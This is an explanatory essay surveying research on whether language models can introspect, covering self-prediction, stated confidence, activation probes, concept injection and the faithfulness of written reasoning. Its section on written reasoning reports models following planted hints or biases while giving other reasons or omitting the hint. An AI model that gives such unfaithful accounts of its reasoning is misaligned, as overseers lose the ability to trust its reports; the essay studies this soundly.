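A model can correctly judge the reasoning it states without assessing the inference it made. Suppose a model reads a story about a surgeon with a beard and infers that the surgeon is a man. When asked why, it mentions the beard. When asked whether that reasoning is sound, it correctly says yes. But if the model would also have said "man" had the story never mentioned a beard, then the link from "surgeon" to "man" produced the answer. The model has approved a different inference, and it will make the same bad one about the next surgeon.

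Scoring verdicts against an answer key doesn't reveal this problem, because the verdict is right and the problem is how the model reached it. The model may have some access to its own processing, even if that access is partial and unreliable. Or it may judge itself as an outsider would, by reading the text and applying what it knows about models and problems in general. In the second case, another model could judge the work equally well, and perhaps better, since models tend to accept their own wrong answers.

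### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who sleeps while an experimenter takes their temperature, then wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. Anyone else could have read the thermometer too. They propose that an AI system introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

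Their experiment was about another kind of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The researchers then had models judge one another's sentences. No model judged its own temperature more accurately than other models did, and none did better than guessing.

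This comparison distinguishes the two readings. A model that judges itself only from evidence that others also have should not judge itself consistently better than another model with the same evidence could judge it.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. Every model they tested predicted itself more accurately than other models predicted it. However, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues note in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) that this advantage was often limited to simple settings and didn't consistently carry over to new kinds of task. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models' stated judgements of sentences' grammar matched the probabilities those models gave the sentences no better than they matched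 other models' probabilities.

A model could have a clear advantage in predicting its own behavior without observing its own processing, because it can predict what it would do by starting to do it, much as people find out whether they can solve a riddle by trying. That may count as privileged access on Song and Lederman's definition, since another model cannot do it with as little computation. But it is of little use for catching bad inferences, since the model will often repeat the mistake.

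### Stated confidence

Much of the research on stated confidence starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They found that larger models were well calibrated on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. These judgements improved when the model first saw several of its other attempts. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before proposing one. This ability partly carried over to new tasks, but the probabilities were less well calibrated on them.

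The model's predicted probability that it knew an answer rose when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint. That is sensible, but an outsider who saw the same prompt would also become more confident that the model knew the answer.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, compared models' predictions about themselves with another model's predictions about them. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which exam questions each model would answer correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. But Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have scored about the same.

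The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than Llama3-70B, on records of which questions eight models, including Llama3-70B, had answered correctly. Qwen3-8B was then 2.4 percentage points more accurate than Llama3-70B's own confidence at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct. This doesn't rule out that Llama3-70B has some access to its own processing.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions on general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming, and then compared the models in pairs. Suppose GPT-5.2 says it can answer a question and a Claude model says it can't. If these self-assessments are accurate, GPT-5.2 should usually do better on that question. But differences in confidence had almost no relation to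 differences in performance, and even that weak relation disappeared once the researchers accounted for some models being better overall.

The models largely agreed on which factual questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. Their shared judgments of difficulty matched their results mostly on questions that all of them got right or all of them got wrong. A model could therefore look well calibrated across a whole test even if its judgments reflected nothing specific to that model.

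Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but only when a model trained to reason at length was paired with one that was not. The reasoning models tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting reasonably don't count this as self-knowledge, although a user may care only that the answer is accurate. They also found that the models' working contained information not reflected in their verdicts. On three of the six collections, a simple formula based on surface features of the working predicted success better than the model's own yes or no.

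*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that a model's confidence is less well calibrated when an answer appears as the model's own than when it appears in the user's message. A model with useful inside information about its answers should show the opposite pattern.

### Predicting correctness from activations

A network may also contain information about whether an answer is correct that is missing from its stated verdict. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for such information in the activations of models that reach several provisional answers while they reason. They split each piece of reasoning where a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check" marked a new attempt, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract each part's answer and compare it with the correct one. They then trained a small classifier to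 predict, from the activations at the end of each part, whether its answer was correct.

The table shows the results for a reasoning version of Llama with 8 billion weights. Each figure is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on school mathematics | Tested on competition mathematics | Tested on logic puzzles |
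|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The model did not fully use this information. The researchers shortened its reasoning by up to 24% without losing accuracy by stopping it once the classifier was confident enough in an answer.

Training the classifier requires an external oracle. Contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues, avoids this but may find a feature other than truth. A trained classifier would be most useful on questions without known answers, so it matters how well it transfers between tasks. In the table, the classifier transfers well between the two kinds of mathematics but poorly from mathematics to logic. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on different tasks had little in common, and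 that combinations of them did not transfer reliably either. Training on more varied material may help. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier study in which transfer improved after training on more than 40 datasets, though this requires even more labels.

Activations can also predict success for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. A classifier may have learned only which questions are easy, and another model's activations might reveal that too. Ashuach and colleagues checked this with three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. To predict which questions one model would answer correctly, they trained one classifier on that model's activations as it processed the question, and others on different models' activations for the same question.

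On the full set of questions, a model's own activations had no clear advantage in predicting its success. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so signs that one would succeed usually applied to another too. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations predicted its success on factual questions better in every comparison, by about 5%. They still had no advantage on mathematical questions.

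A likely explanation is that each model has stored different facts, while any model can detect the difficulty of a mathematics problem from its text. The result for mathematics is discouraging, because judging an inference is more like solving a problem than recalling a fact. But these classifiers used only activations from the question, so they could not have detected an error partway through a solution.

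The result for facts differs from that of Moran and Whiting, who found no such self-knowledge in stated confidence. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that a network can contain some information about its own success that its stated verdict omits.

### Marks of a faulty step

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, examined how Llama 3.1 8B produced individual reasoning steps. They replaced some of the network's components with *transcoders*, which imitate the original calculation but use only a few of their many features at a time. Researchers can often tell what a feature stands for, such as multiplication. For each step, a program traced which features influenced the output and recorded their connections as a graph. They then trained a classifier to recognise bad steps from properties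 of the graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

A program labelled the steps in arithmetic and formal logic. A larger Llama model labelled the steps in school word problems, and people reviewed many of its labels. Given one bad arithmetic step and one good one, the classifier ranked the bad step as more suspect 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best rival method. For word problems, the figures were 70% and 63%.

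Bad steps are rare, so even the arithmetic classifier would raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the bad steps, it had to flag 37% of the good ones. If 10 steps in 1,000 were bad, it would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 367 good steps. The classifiers also transferred poorly between tasks. One trained on arithmetic scored 57% on word problems, and one trained on word problems scored 46% on logic, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well as those trained on one task for arithmetic and word problems, but worse for logic.

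Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct a mistake by changing the model's features. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, which gave 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication. The researchers traced the warning to a very active feature associated with multiplication and set it to zero at that point. The model then added 7 to 14, multiplied the result by 7 and got the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

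This is good evidence that the multiplication feature helped to cause that mistake. It is weaker evidence about the classifier's warnings in general, because a few successes don't show how often such corrections work, and suppressing multiplication could also spoil a step that needs it. The researchers, rather than the model, did the inspecting, with tools they consider too resource-intensive for everyday use. The model's text gave no sign of the problem. The model wrote that it would follow the order of operations and then presented the multiplication as the next step.

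### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their working before they answer, but this working may not show what led to the answer. In a 2023 experiment described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the first option was always correct. The models then tended to choose the first option in new questions, but generally gave other reasons for their choices.

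*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a reasoning model's answer:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the working and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the working | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

In about two-thirds of these cases, the answer doesn't mention the hint, and in about one in eight, neither the answer nor the working does. The study used a keyword search, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it, so the true rate of disclosure is probably lower. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), disclosure also varies a lot between families of models, and models disclose hints that apply social pressure less often than hints that involve breaking a rule.

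Written reasoning can be misleading even without artificially planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites cases in which a model answers yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". The reasoning for each answer may look acceptable on its own, but something other than the sizes of X and Y must have influenced at least one of the answers.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models make and explain judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's judgement on a slightly different case, with and without seeing the original explanation.

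The explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in predictions. For example, if predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 76% with them, the explanations have added 6 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 20%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

That is some of the best evidence that models have an advantage in explaining themselves, but it doesn't show that they inspect the computation behind an answer. A model that gives great weight to a patient's age when it makes a diagnosis may also do so when it invents a reason for one. Its explanation would then be informative, even though it wouldn't be a report of the computation that produced the diagnosis.

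Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a vehicle would continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. A judge that assessed the stated principle might well approve it, even though the principle had not determined the choice.

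### Planted concepts

A more direct way to test a self-report is to change the internal state and see whether the report changes with it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models. For example, to find the activation pattern for "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could insert thoughts into its activations, inserted the pattern and asked whether it detected an inserted thought.

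The model had to say that it detected a thought before naming the concept. Otherwise, the inserted pattern might have made it write "dust", and it could then have inferred from its own text that something was odd. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard and named the right concept in about 20% of trials when the patterns were inserted at the best strength and location in the network. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion, so the underlying rate is probably below 3%. The patterns also did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered "no", so they were not simply making it more likely to say "yes" in general.

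Most trials failed, sometimes oddly. With "ocean" inserted, the model said that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

A denial may also depend on the wording of the question. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers inserted a concept while a model processed earlier text, then removed it before asking about the insertion. The model said yes with a probability of 0.3% when there had been an insertion and 0.2% when there had not. When the prompt explained how a model might detect an insertion, the probability of a correct yes rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

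In another experiment, closer to self-assessment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both conditions, so the verdict must have depended partly on the activations. Relying on them can also make the verdict wrong, since the model accepted a word it had not chosen.

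Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable and that the setting is unnatural. Detecting a concept is also easier than detecting a bad inference. For example, Boghossian's gloomy man, who goes from thinking that he is having fun to thinking about the suffering in the world, may be well aware of both thoughts without noticing that the first doesn't support the second.

### Representations a model can put into words

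In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic investigated which of its internal states a model can report. For each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, they averaged over a thousand texts to calculate which pattern of activations tends to make the model produce it, immediately or later. At any moment, these patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

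The model's reports depend heavily on a small part of the network's representations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked soccer when it silently chose a sport, but after the researchers swapped the soccer pattern for the rugby one, it reported rugby. They then split the network's representation of each concept into a part made of these reportable patterns and a remainder. Swapping the reportable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for swapping the remainder, even though the remainder contained about 93% of the variation.

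Some of the model's reasoning uses the same patterns. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps changed the answer as expected in 70% of trials on a set of 50 two-step questions. If Claude says it thought of a spider in such a case, it is naming something its answer depended on.

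Other processing seems to bypass these patterns. Claude can continue a passage of fixed-width lines and break each line in about the right place, so the network must track line length. In one example, no number appeared among the reportable patterns while Claude did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and Claude answered "46". Replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed the answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks. Claude can therefore report the length correctly using a representation that it does not use to decide where to break the line.

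Gurnee and colleagues also found that recalling a single fact can bypass the reportable patterns. Many material inferences, such as the step from "whale" to "mammal", may work more like recall than like the spider question. If so, the link from "surgeon" to "man" could influence an answer even though the model couldn't report it. The researchers' method covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the vocabulary, so it may miss some reportable ones. Even if a model correctly says it assumed the surgeon was a man, it may be drawing on what it has read about this common bias.
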